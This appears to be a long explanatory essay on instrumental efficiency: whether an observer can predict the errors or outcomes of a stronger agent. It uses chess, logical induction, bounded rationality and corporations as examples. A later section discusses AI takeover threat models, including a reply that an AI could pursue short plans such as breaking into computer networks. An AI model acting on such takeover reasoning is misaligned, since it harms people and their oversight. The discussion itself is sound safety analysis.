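Suppose someone argues that a paperclip maximiser would follow plan X, and an observer thinks of a plan Y that seems to yield more paperclips. If the agent is instrumentally efficient for this observer, either it will not follow X, or Y is worse than it looks, or X is better than it looks. Arbital recommends that the observer usually just say that the agent wouldn't follow X, because Y would produce more paperclips. Otherwise people can defend a favourite prediction indefinitely by supposing that Y has some hidden defect.

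The inference rules out X but doesn't show that the agent will use Y, because the agent may have found something better than both. The observer must also be right about the agent's goal and options. For example, a spectator who doesn't know that a draw is enough for first prize will think a player who settles for one has made a mistake.

Real agents are rarely known to be efficient, so the conclusion is usually a matter of degree. For example, an observer might be wrong about which of two plans is better 10% of the time, while the agent chooses the worse plan 1% of the time, with independent errors. If the observer prefers Y but the agent chooses X, either the observer was right and the agent made a mistake (probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009), or the observer was wrong and the agent chose correctly (probability 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099). The chance that the agent made the mistake is therefore 0.009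 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%.

If the agent chooses the worse plan 30% of the time, the same calculation gives a 79% chance that the observer is right, so the observer should trust their own judgement. At 10%, the agent errs as often as the observer, and the chance is 50%. In this simple model, the observer should defer whenever the agent errs less often than they do, and the case for deferring grows with the gap. Full efficiency is the extreme case in which the observer always defers.

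### How long a real flaw can stay hidden

An observer who finds no flaws may be watching an agent that has none, or may not have watched for long enough. Chess players measure advantages in pawns, and giving up a whole pawn for nothing usually counts as a mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an engine has a habit that costs it 0.05 pawns each time. A club player reviews these moves and estimates how much each one gave away, but the individual estimates are off by a standard deviation of 1 pawn. The average of *n* independent estimates has a standard error of 1/√*n* pawns. To distinguish a cost of 0.05 from zero at the usual 95% level, the player needs 0.05 to be at least 1.96 standard errors, which gives

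$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times 1}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 1{,}540$$

If the habit appears once a game, the player needs about 1,540 games to detect it. If it affects every move of a 40-move game, 39 games are enough, but the habit would lose the engine two pawns a game. A habit that loses half as much per move takes four times as many moves to detect.

The calculation makes the player's task look easier than it is. With 1,540 moves there is only about an even chance of detecting the habit, and an 80% chance requires about 3,140 moves. The player must also know which habit to look for. Someone who checks a hundred harmless habits at the same standard should expect about five false alarms. The formula also assumes that the player's misjudgements cancel out. If the player undervalues quiet moves by a tenth of a pawn on average, watching more games makes them more certain of a wrong answer.

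If the observer has a stronger engine, whose estimates are off by only 0.1 pawns, the same formula gives about 15 moves. For the club player, a short record with no detectable flaw is weak evidence that there is none, because after 50 moves they could expect to notice only habits that lose more than about 0.28 pawns each time.

### Errors and style

An observer may also predict a habit that does no harm. Suppose an engine often has three equally good moves and always plays the one its code lists first. An observer who has noticed this will predict the right move every time, while someone who knows only that the engine plays to win will be right a third of the time. But both will make the same forecast of who wins, and the observer who knows the habit can't suggest a better move. Modelling the engine as simply playing to win can therefore predict its moves poorly and still predict the results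 as well as a model that includes the habit.

A regularity of this sort is a style. Instrumental efficiency permits styles, because it only requires that the observer can't find a better strategy. Arbital's informal description is therefore too strong. On that description, an ordinary player should expect no explanation of the 2015 engine's moves except that they were likely to win. But an engine that moved its queen whenever this made no difference to its chances of winning would still satisfy the definition, and the habit would help explain its moves. To tell an error from a style, the observer has to ask whether the agent would do better without the habit.

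In practice this is hard to answer, because the value of a move depends on the opponent. The pseudonymous blog post *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) points out that engines give different estimates of how much a move worsens a position, and that elite players sometimes choose moves that engines rate poorly. They may prepare an opening that gives up 0.3 pawns by an engine's evaluation if they expect the opponent not to know it. In fast games they may give up half a pawn or more to reach a complicated position that they expect to handle better than their opponent. An observer who scored these moves with an engine would count them as errors, even though they may have improved the player's chances of winning.

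A habit that looks harmless can also be a weakness. As apriiori notes, someone could in principle memorise a sequence of moves that beats a given engine, provided that the engine always replies in the same way. Each reply might be as good as the alternatives when judged alone, but an opponent who can predict them all could plan a win in advance. Finding such a sequence would take far more analysis than a club player can do, so the habit may be a style relative to the club player but an error relative to someone with enough computing power to exploit it.

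### Replacing the observer with a class of programs

Because it is hard to say exactly which strategies or estimates a person could think of, two mathematical theories replace the person with a class of computer programs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this idea to beliefs about mathematics. Their reasoner gives probabilities to logical statements, such as "the billionth digit of π is a 7", and revises them every day as a slow process of deduction proves more statements.

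Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell at the current ones. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. To define exploitation, let *T<sub>i</sub>* be the trader's purchases and sales on day *i*, *P* the reasoner's prices, and *D<sub>n</sub>* the statements proved by day *n*. Let *W* be any assignment of true and false to all statements that fits *D<sub>n</sub>* and the basic rules of logic. The trader exploits the prices if the set of possible values of its holdings,

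$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(P)\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader can gain without bound while risking only a fixed amount.

For example, suppose that the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process has proved the statement, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. It never risked more than the money it spent before the proof appeared.

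Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is a computable reasoner that no such trader can exploit. Their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, each with a capped budget, and each day searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount. Traders must respond smoothly to prices, because otherwise no price would be stable for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents.

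This result comes close to epistemic efficiency, with efficient programs as the observers. Suppose an efficient program lists statements that the deductive process will eventually settle, and an efficient rule selects some of them, possibly using the reasoner's probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average gap between the reasoner's probabilities and the truth on the selected statements repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, so if the average converges, it converges to zero. If the answers to earlier statements also become available quickly enough, the average always converges to zero.

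One example shows that a reasoner can err badly without being predictably biased. The statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the truth of every statement in a block depends on whether one particular digit of π is even. The digits are too far along for the reasoner to compute in time, so it should give each statement a probability of 50%. When it reaches a block of a billion true statements, it is wrong by 50 percentage points in the same direction a billion times. Its record looks terrible, but nobody with similar computing power could have known which way to correct it.

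Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a comparable theory for choices. At each step *t*, an agent faces a set of options, picks one, states an estimate *α<sub>t</sub>* of the reward it will get, and receives a reward *r<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1. The observers are hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward *h<sub>t</sub>*. The agent must meet two conditions. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

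$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha_t-r_t)\le 0$$

It must also have good reason to ignore any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get. If a hypothesis does this only finitely often, the agent owes it nothing. Otherwise the agent must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation at some set of times *M*, and the hypothesis's record,

$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

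must fall towards minus infinity over the times at which the agent rejects it. A hypothesis that keeps its promises never builds up such a record, so the agent has to match it eventually.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a bet that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. An agent with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit. A bounded agent that can't predict the digits better than chance must take the bet when the payment is below 0.5 and the payment when it is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare over time. More generally, if efficient programs can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward each time, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average.

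Oesterheld and colleagues judge a hypothesis only by what happens when the agent follows it. Another of their examples shows why. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, an onlooker can say that the other would have paid more. If that counted as inefficiency, no agent could be efficient. A definition of instrumental efficiency therefore has to compare strategies that the agent could actually follow, such as always taking the certain option, which earns 0.5 each time, and always taking the other, which earns nothing.

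The theory also gives a precise sense in which the agent must be stronger than its observers. Suppose an agent meets the criterion for every hypothesis that can be computed within a given growth rate of running time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, the agent cannot run within that rate. But its running time only has to exceed the rate by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes.

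### What the theories guarantee only in the limit

Both theories describe what happens eventually, and neither specifies how long an observer must wait. A trader that profits from the reasoner's mistakes for a million days and then never again has made only a bounded gain, so it does not count as having exploited the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a date by which the reasoner will be confident of it. They call their algorithm impractical and inefficient in its use of resources. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that their theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. ARCHES is concerned with how much computation particular tasks require, and the theory offers no usable estimates of this.

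The guarantees for choices are similar. An agent that satisfies the criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues may bet foolishly on the digits of π at first, as long as it learns. Because the criterion concerns averages, the agent may even keep making foreseeable mistakes forever if they become rare enough, whereas Arbital's efficient agent makes none. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best way to use, for instance, ten hours of computing time on any given problem.

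The theorems therefore show that a computable agent can eventually reach a point where no program in a whole class of weaker programs can exploit its errors. They give no reason to think that a particular chess engine or AI model has reached this point. An observer would have to infer that from the agent's record or from how its makers optimised it.

### Whether the argument needs efficiency

Epistemic efficiency relative to humans means roughly being smarter than they are in every way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for his work on training AI with human feedback, questioned the importance of this demanding standard in the comments on Arbital's page. Most discussions of AI risk concern systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and Christiano saw no reason why the safety problem or the economic value of AI should change much once systems are smarter in every way.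 He called this kind of superintelligence a sufficient condition for many interesting phenomena, "but not a necessary condition for almost anything". He also thought that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to assume, as a first step, something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

The reply on the page defends efficiency as something to expect from any agent with enough cognitive power, with precedents in market prices and game-playing programs. The concept is also a compact answer to people who say that a powerful AI will do X to achieve some goal when a human can already see a better way to achieve it. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but adds that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is not relevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess. This last claim conflicts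 with Arbital's own page on ability levels, according to which an AI can be strongly superhuman and still make moves that human masters can see are wrong.

Christiano is right about most individual predictions. To conclude that an agent won't use plan X, an observer only needs to believe that it will notice plan Y, and an agent with many blind spots may still notice Y. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* agrees that efficiency is sufficient but not necessary for an AI to use any tactic that a human can think of. An observer needs the stronger assumption of efficiency to treat the agent as a maximiser throughout a domain without checking whether it would see each opportunity.

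### Whether corporations qualify

The comments began as an argument about corporations, which people sometimes describe as existing superintelligences. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts this description only in a limited sense. Of the kinds of superintelligence the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes, corporations come closest to the collective kind, but he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

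Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a corporation's abilities depend on how well people can divide up the work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, and Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World". The article suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies often seem to make worse strategic decisions than their own chief executives would.

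Corporations also make mistakes that outsiders can predict. A company's share price often rises as soon as the company dismisses a chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had considered a mistake for years. Investors can profit from a mistake in the share price by trading until the mistake disappears, but they usually have no comparable way to profit from correcting the company's strategy, so strategic mistakes can last. The price may therefore be efficient even though the company isn't. Arbital adds that if companies were instrumentally efficient, anyone could get the best reactor design humans can imagine just by writing a suitable contract.

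Christiano thinks people reason better about AI when they imagine an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human, and that a good method for aligning organisations with human values would be worth examining for AI too. Neither point requires corporations to be free of predictable errors. He did not defend the efficiency of corporations, and said his view would be the same even if they were epistemically efficient.

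A company can have flaws that an observer can predict. Arbital notes that an executive may pass up a profit for the firm out of fear of personal legal liability. An observer who knows this about an executive should expect the firm to decline a profitable but legally risky deal, and would predict less accurately by assuming that the firm will do whatever earns the most.

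## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

An observer who can predict none of an agent's errors still needs some way to predict what the agent will achieve. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge faced this difficulty in his work. He never wrote the sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge as saying that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own. He thought that once such intelligences existed, the real world would also "pass beyond our understanding".

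Yudkowsky argues that people can say something about what a more intelligent agent will do, even though they can't say exactly what it will do. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell from their moves which of them is better. In any position he can only guess at the best move, so he makes the same guess whichever of them is playing. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't help him predict any single move, but it does lead him to expect a final position in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

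His other example is a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. They need to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. Unlike astronomers, who predict the planets' positions by working forward from their current ones, the visitor doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

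Vingean uncertainty is Arbital's term for being less sure of a stronger agent's next action and more sure of the eventual outcome.

### Why a weaker player cannot predict every move

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. A club player who could always predict Deep Blue's moves within the time allowed could play as well by copying them, so club players can't predict them all. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't either, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the rule it used to choose moves.

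This argument shows only that the weaker player must mispredict at least one move. Suppose they predict each move correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. Their chance of copying Deep Blue perfectly through a 40-move game is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%, and a single wrong move can lose the game. An observer may therefore predict most of a stronger player's moves and still be much weaker.

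Unpredictable moves are not by themselves evidence of strength, since even a grandmaster can't predict exactly how a beginner will blunder. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an AI less competent than humans overall may still surprise them because it searches among options they find hard to handle.

The principle doesn't apply to games that the observer can play perfectly. Anyone who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Arbital adds the condition that the opponent can only make marks on the grid, because a machine that could get onto the internet might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

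An observer with enough time could also predict every move. A commenter on Arbital's page about the principle notes that someone could do this by working through Deep Blue's program on paper. This is Dennett's design stance, and it would work in principle. But at one position a second, without sleep, a person would need almost 16 years to get through the 500 million positions that Stockfish can search in a second. The commenter wonders whether Deep Blue is more intelligent than people or just faster. The bounded-observer argument doesn't depend on the answer, because time is one of the observer's limits.

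Arbital's statement of the principle also rules out machine help for the observer. An observer with an identical copy of the engine can predict its moves by running the copy, but can also use the copy to play as well as the engine, and so is no longer the weaker party.

### The same probabilities with a different result

A club player who can't predict Deep Blue's moves still shouldn't treat them as random, and a thought experiment on Arbital shows why. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer gives every legal move a probability. If there are 20 legal moves, even someone who knows nothing about chess can give each one 5% and be well calibrated, meaning that events they rate at 5% happen 5% of the time.

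A hypothetical player called RandomBlue chooses each move at random, using the observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's move. In any given position, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but they expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue should be weaker than the observer because the observer always plays the move that looks best to them, while RandomBlue plays that move only as often as the observer expects Deep Blue to.

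For example, suppose an exam has 50 long multiplication problems, each with four possible answers, and an observer has no time to work any of them out. For each problem, the observer gives every answer a 25% chance of being the one an expert will choose, and does the same for a student who guesses at random. Yet they expect the expert to get nearly all 50 right and the student to get 12 or 13. They know the expert will almost always choose the correct answer, even though they don't know which answer that is.

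An observer who could do the multiplication instantly would give the expert a high probability of choosing the correct answer and the student 25%, so the two forecasts would no longer match. In chess, likewise, the observer's probabilities can be equal for Deep Blue and RandomBlue only because the observer can't compute the whole game. Arbital describes this as a lack of logical omniscience, which is the ability to see every consequence of what one already knows. An observer without this ability has beliefs about the result that their probabilities for individual moves don't contain.

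### What a surprising move tells the observer

The two opponents also give the observer different reasons to revise their expectations. Suppose there are only two sensible moves, *x* and *z*, and the observer estimates each one's value to the player making it, in pawns. The estimate is 0 for *x*, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and −1 for *z*, with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed. The strong agent knows both true values and plays the better move.

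The difference between the values, *z* − *x*, then has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The agent plays *z* when this difference is above zero, which has a probability of

$$P(z\text{ played})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{\sqrt{1.25}}\right)\approx 0.19$$

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to the given point. If the agent does play *z*, the observer learns that *z* is better than *x* and should revise both estimates:

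$$E[z\mid z\text{ played}]=-1+\frac{1^2}{\sqrt{1.25}}\,\lambda\approx 0.29$$

$$E[x\mid z\text{ played}]=0-\frac{0.5^2}{\sqrt{1.25}}\,\lambda\approx -0.32$$

Here λ is about 1.44, which is the height of the standard normal curve at −0.89, the point used in the first formula, divided by the area under the curve to the left of that point. The estimate for *z* changes more because the observer was less sure of it.

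Before the move, the observer expects the agent to get about 0.11 pawns from the position. This is more than the 0 they expect from *x*, because the agent will choose *z* whenever *z* is better. After seeing *z*, they expect 0.29 pawns. RandomBlue also plays *z* 19% of the time, but its choice contains no information about the moves' values.

| Observer's estimate, in pawns | Strong agent | RandomBlue |
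|---|---|---|
| Position before the move | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Value of *x* after *z* is played | −0.32 | 0 |
| Value of *z* after *z* is played | 0.29 | −1 |
| Position after *z* is played | 0.29 | −1 |

The observer gave the move the same probability in both cases, but according to Arbital, seeing it raises the observer's estimate of the strong agent's chance of winning and lowers the estimate for RandomBlue.

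A surprising move by a strong agent is usually a reason to expect a better result for it, but there are exceptions, even if the agent never makes a mistake. If we swap the standard deviations, the observer is fairly sure that *z* is poor but much less sure about *x*. The probability that the agent plays *z* is still 19%, but after seeing it, the observer should rate *z* at about −0.68 and *x* at about −1.29. The agent has probably noticed a serious problem with *x* and settled for a poor alternative, so the observer should now expect a worse result for the agent than before. This is less likely when there are many legal moves, because every other move would have to be bad, whereas a single hidden strength in *z* is enough to explain the choice.

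The agent's skill matters too. Suppose the agent estimates the two values with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 pawn, and plays whichever move it rates higher. The observer should then revise *z* only to −0.34 and *x* to −0.16, so they should still think *x* was better. Their forecast for the position falls from −0.05 to −0.34. A surprising move is evidence of a hidden strength only if the observer already has reason to think the agent judges moves well.

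### How confident to be about the result

Chess players have a standard way of turning differences in strength into forecasts. The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on their results. If players A and B have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the usual formula for A's expected score is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

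A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points above their opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a player rated 800 points above has an expected score of about 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten.

An observer doesn't need to be able to read a chessboard to use the formula. Suppose they think the stronger player has three plausible moves at every turn. Over 40 moves, that gives 3<sup>40</sup> possible sequences of choices, more than 10<sup>19</sup>. If the rating gap is 800 points, the observer can still expect the stronger player to score 0.99.

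An expected score differs from a probability of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 0.91 could mean winning 91% of games and losing the rest, or winning 82% and drawing 18%. The exact figure also depends on the assumed curve. FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, uses a table that gives 0.92 for a gap of 392 to 411 points and rounds the score to 1.0 above 735 points. When it updates the rating of a player rated below 2650, FIDE treats any gap of more than 400 points as 400.

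Ratings are comparable only among players in the same pool, so an observer can't just subtract a club player's national rating from an engine's rating on a computer list. A single rating per player also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A commenter in *shortform 2*, an online discussion, mentions a chess program that starts without its queen and does better against humans than Stockfish does with the same handicap, although Stockfish is stronger in ordinary games. A rating earned in one kind of contest may therefore be a poor predictor of results in another.

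### Which results become predictable

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought predicting a result without the steps was nothing special. One pointed out that a pinball follows an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole, and asked whether gravity was a genius. Another replied that someone who knew the probability of every bounce could calculate that the ball would reach the bottom, without thinking of it as aiming for anything. Knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict his win, because, as the RandomBlue example shows, the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

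A thermostat is a harder case, because it does have a target. If someone sets a room to 20°C, they can predict the temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter who gave this example thinks Kasparov and the driver are no more mysterious than the thermostat. All three vary their actions with the circumstances, so the result stays the same.

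The comparison with a thermostat is right about how the result comes about, but the observer's ignorance has a different cause in each case. With enough information about the weather and the room, an observer could predict exactly when the thermostat would switch on. A club player already has all the information about a chess position and still can't work out Kasparov's move. Vinge's principle applies only to ignorance that comes from a lack of skill or computing power. Predictable results are more common than this kind of ignorance, and even very simple systems can produce them.

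To make the same kind of forecast about a more intelligent agent's decisions outside games, the observer needs to know roughly what the agent wants. The rules of chess define a win, and Deep Blue's programmers built it to pursue one. If they had built it to make games last as long as possible, its skill would have made a quick win less likely. Even a vague idea of the goal can be enough if it rules out many possible outcomes. For example, a passenger who expects a driver to take them to the airport can rule out every other destination without knowing the route.

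Skill must also matter more than luck and the starting position. Suppose the better player has a 52% chance of winning each round of a game, independently of the others. An observer can predict the winner of a single round only slightly more reliably than a coin toss. Over 1,000 rounds, the better player has about an 89% chance of winning more than half. A one-off decision may be more like the single round. A starting disadvantage can also be too large for skill to overcome, as when the stronger chess player begins with far fewer pieces.

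The domain also needs limits that the observer understands. The club player can assume that Stockfish will win by moving pieces and that no third player will join the game. In business or politics, the agent and its rivals may have options that the observer hasn't considered. The agent may then find another route to its goal or meet an unexpected obstacle, and an observer who can't list these options and obstacles has little basis for a figure like 0.99.

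### Whether intelligence helps as much over long periods

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over …* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less in real-world strategy than in chess. They are responding to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own could take control from humans. They accept, for the sake of argument, that AI will become far better than today's humans in many fields, but doubt that this will give it a decisive advantage in long-range planning.

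Barak and Edelman's main reason is that events become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. Advanced weather models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods until even the best model does no better than a simple rule. Barak and Edelman expect something similar in companies and countries, where a plan depends on many people who are themselves hard to predict. A queen sacrifice in chess may work because the engine has checked every important reply, but an equally elaborate ten-year business plan would depend on a long chain of guesses, and an error in any of them could ruin it.

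They therefore distinguish long-term goals from short-term ones, whose results people can judge on their own merits. Designing a bridge, writing a piece of software and winning a chess game are short-term, while choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is long-term. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They also think it is a mistake to compare an AI planner with unaided humans, because the humans will have short-term AI tools. Their example is a competition between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

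As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, who earned a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to running a large company, they would expect its leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

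Readers who replied to Barak and Edelman pointed out that companies may choose leaders for several qualities. Even if more intelligence always helped, selecting for charisma or experience would lower the leaders' average test score. If success depended equally on ten independent traits, people in the top 0.1% overall would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, not far from the Swedish figure. The scores are therefore compatible with a steady benefit from intelligence. They suggest that intelligence is only one of many things that matter, but because they come from humans, they can't show what a much larger difference in intelligence would do.

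Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the comparison with the weather. In many chaotic systems, small errors grow until knowing the starting conditions no longer helps a forecaster, and long-run behaviour follows a fixed pattern. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology are different because they have kept growing and are still far from any physical limit. A planner who gains more of either can keep the advantage. Barak replied that long-run trends have a predictable part, which a simple model captures best, and a chaotic part, which no one can predict. Kosoy answered that faster processes help steer slower ones, so a planner can start with the long-term trend and work back to what needs to happen now.

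Planning also involves more than forecasting, because an agent can act, see what happens and adjust, whereas a weather forecaster has to be right in advance and can't change the weather. The thermostat keeps a room at 20°C for months without predicting the weather, and the driver can take another road if the first is closed. An agent with a long-term goal may therefore need much less foresight than a ten-year forecast would. Adjusting helps only if the agent notices problems while it can still correct them. A company that has spent everything on the wrong technology may be unable to switch to another.

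Another reply to Barak and Edelman was that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would use short plans in areas where it was strong, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak thought defenders would have AI tools too, so attackers and defenders would continue to compete much as they do now. A commenter on the essay noted that an AI would need only one elaborate strategy to work, while the essay's title implies that none would. The distinction between short and long goals is also not always clear. Another commenter mentioned Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The programme's value was far from obvious until Perelman completed the proof.

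The essay's point about chaos doesn't depend on its remarks about what AI systems had achieved by 2022, some of which are out of date. If that point is right, an observer should be less confident that a stronger agent will get what it wants in ten years than that it will win a game of chess. This wouldn't mean the observer could find mistakes in the agent's strategy, since an agent can choose as well as anyone could and still fail because of events nobody could foresee. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore weakens predictions about long-term results but leaves open whether the agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a human observer.

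### What the observer can still predict

When the result is too uncertain to forecast, the observer may still be able to set a minimum for how well the agent will do on average. If they can see a plan that would work, and have reason to think the agent is at least as good at finding plans, they should expect it to do at least as well as that plan would. A visitor who knows a 40-minute route to the airport should expect a competent local driver to take about 40 minutes or less, unless something unexpected happens, but shouldn't assume the driver will take the same route.

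The observer may also be able to predict intermediate aims without knowing the final goal. Arbital gives the example of people who find a huge alien machine and don't know its purpose, but recognise hard metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry electricity efficiently. They can infer that its builders wanted to move energy, because this is useful for many purposes. Arbital connects this with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want some of the same things along the way. If the machine has repeatedly had the same kind of effect, the observer can also guess that this effect is its purpose and expect more of it, without knowing what the machine will do next.

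Particular plans are much harder to foresee, and the observer may not recognise a good one even when they see it. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. If they knew that a much more capable engineer was going to cool the house, they could reasonably expect it to be at least as cool as the river water would make it. They might also guess that the engineer would need a source of power, but they couldn't predict the air conditioner.

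## Why optimisation should remove the flaws an observer can see

An observer can rely on a stronger agent's goal only if they can't foresee where the agent will fail to pursue it. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that we should expect this of capable agents because whatever makes them capable also tends to remove their obvious mistakes. His argument has three premises: incoherent preferences lead an agent into choices that leave it worse off; strong optimisation removes such choices when a better alternative is easy to find; and agents powerful enough to matter will have undergone strong optimisation. Critics have attacked all three, though mostly when arguing against the stronger claim that advanced agents will be expected-utility maximisers.

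### How incoherence costs money

Suppose a traveller likes San Francisco more than Berkeley, San Jose more than San Francisco, and Berkeley more than San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to a city they like more than the one they are in. Starting in Berkeley, they ride to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, spending $150 in total. Each ride made sense on its own, but anyone who wants money, or anything money buys, would have done better to stay in Berkeley. The loop is a dominated choice, meaning that some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky adapted the example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

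Circular preferences are easy to recognise as a mistake. The choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s are less obviously wrong. In Yudkowsky's simplified version, some people choose between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. Others choose between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, and most take the 9% chance. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, of $1 million be *a*, and of $5 million be *b*. The two popular choices then require

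$$a>0.9\,b \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.09\,b>0.1\,a$$

Multiplying the second inequality by ten gives 0.9*b* > *a*, which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both choices.

Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining someone who holds both preferences and whose gamble is set by a switch. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, the person wins $1 million on 90 to 99. With the switch at B, they win $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and they pay a cent to move it to B because they prefer the 9% chance of $5 million. Someone then rolls the tens digit. If it isn't a 9, they win nothing wherever the switch is. If it is a 9, A now guarantees $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back to A. They have lost one cent in nine cases out of ten and two cents in the tenth, compared with never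 touching the switch.

The person loses money only by failing to plan. If they know the second offer is coming and that they will accept it, they can see that paying the first cent would gain them nothing, and refuse the first offer. Or they can pay the first cent and resolve to leave the switch at B. Either way they avoid paying to undo their own choice, without giving up their unusual preferences. An observer who knows that someone has Allais preferences can therefore predict some of their choices, but can't conclude that they will lose money.

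### Cheap to foresee, cheap to remove

The traveller can get rid of the taxi loop without knowing any decision theory, and so can its programmers if it is an AI. They only need to notice that $150 is missing.

Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only to flaws that a human can see, which the agent also has the resources to find. He adds that a contradiction big enough for a human to care about probably harms the agent enough to be worth removing.

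A simple cost comparison shows where this reasoning is strong. Suppose that a flaw will occur *n* times and cost *L* on average. An optimiser, whether that is the agent, its makers or a training process, gains by removing it if

$$nL > C_{\text{find}}+C_{\text{fix}}$$

where the terms on the right are the costs of finding the flaw and of fixing it. A traveller who goes round the loop once a week loses $7,800 a year, so $1,000 spent on finding and fixing the problem would pay for itself in seven weeks. An observer who has foreseen the flaw has also shown that it is cheap to find. If the optimiser is at least as good at finding flaws, its *C*<sub>find</sub> can't exceed what the observer spent.

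The observer's success puts no such limit on *C*<sub>fix</sub>, and this is the weakest point in the argument. A smoker and all their friends may know exactly how much harm the habit does, and the smoker may still be unable to stop.

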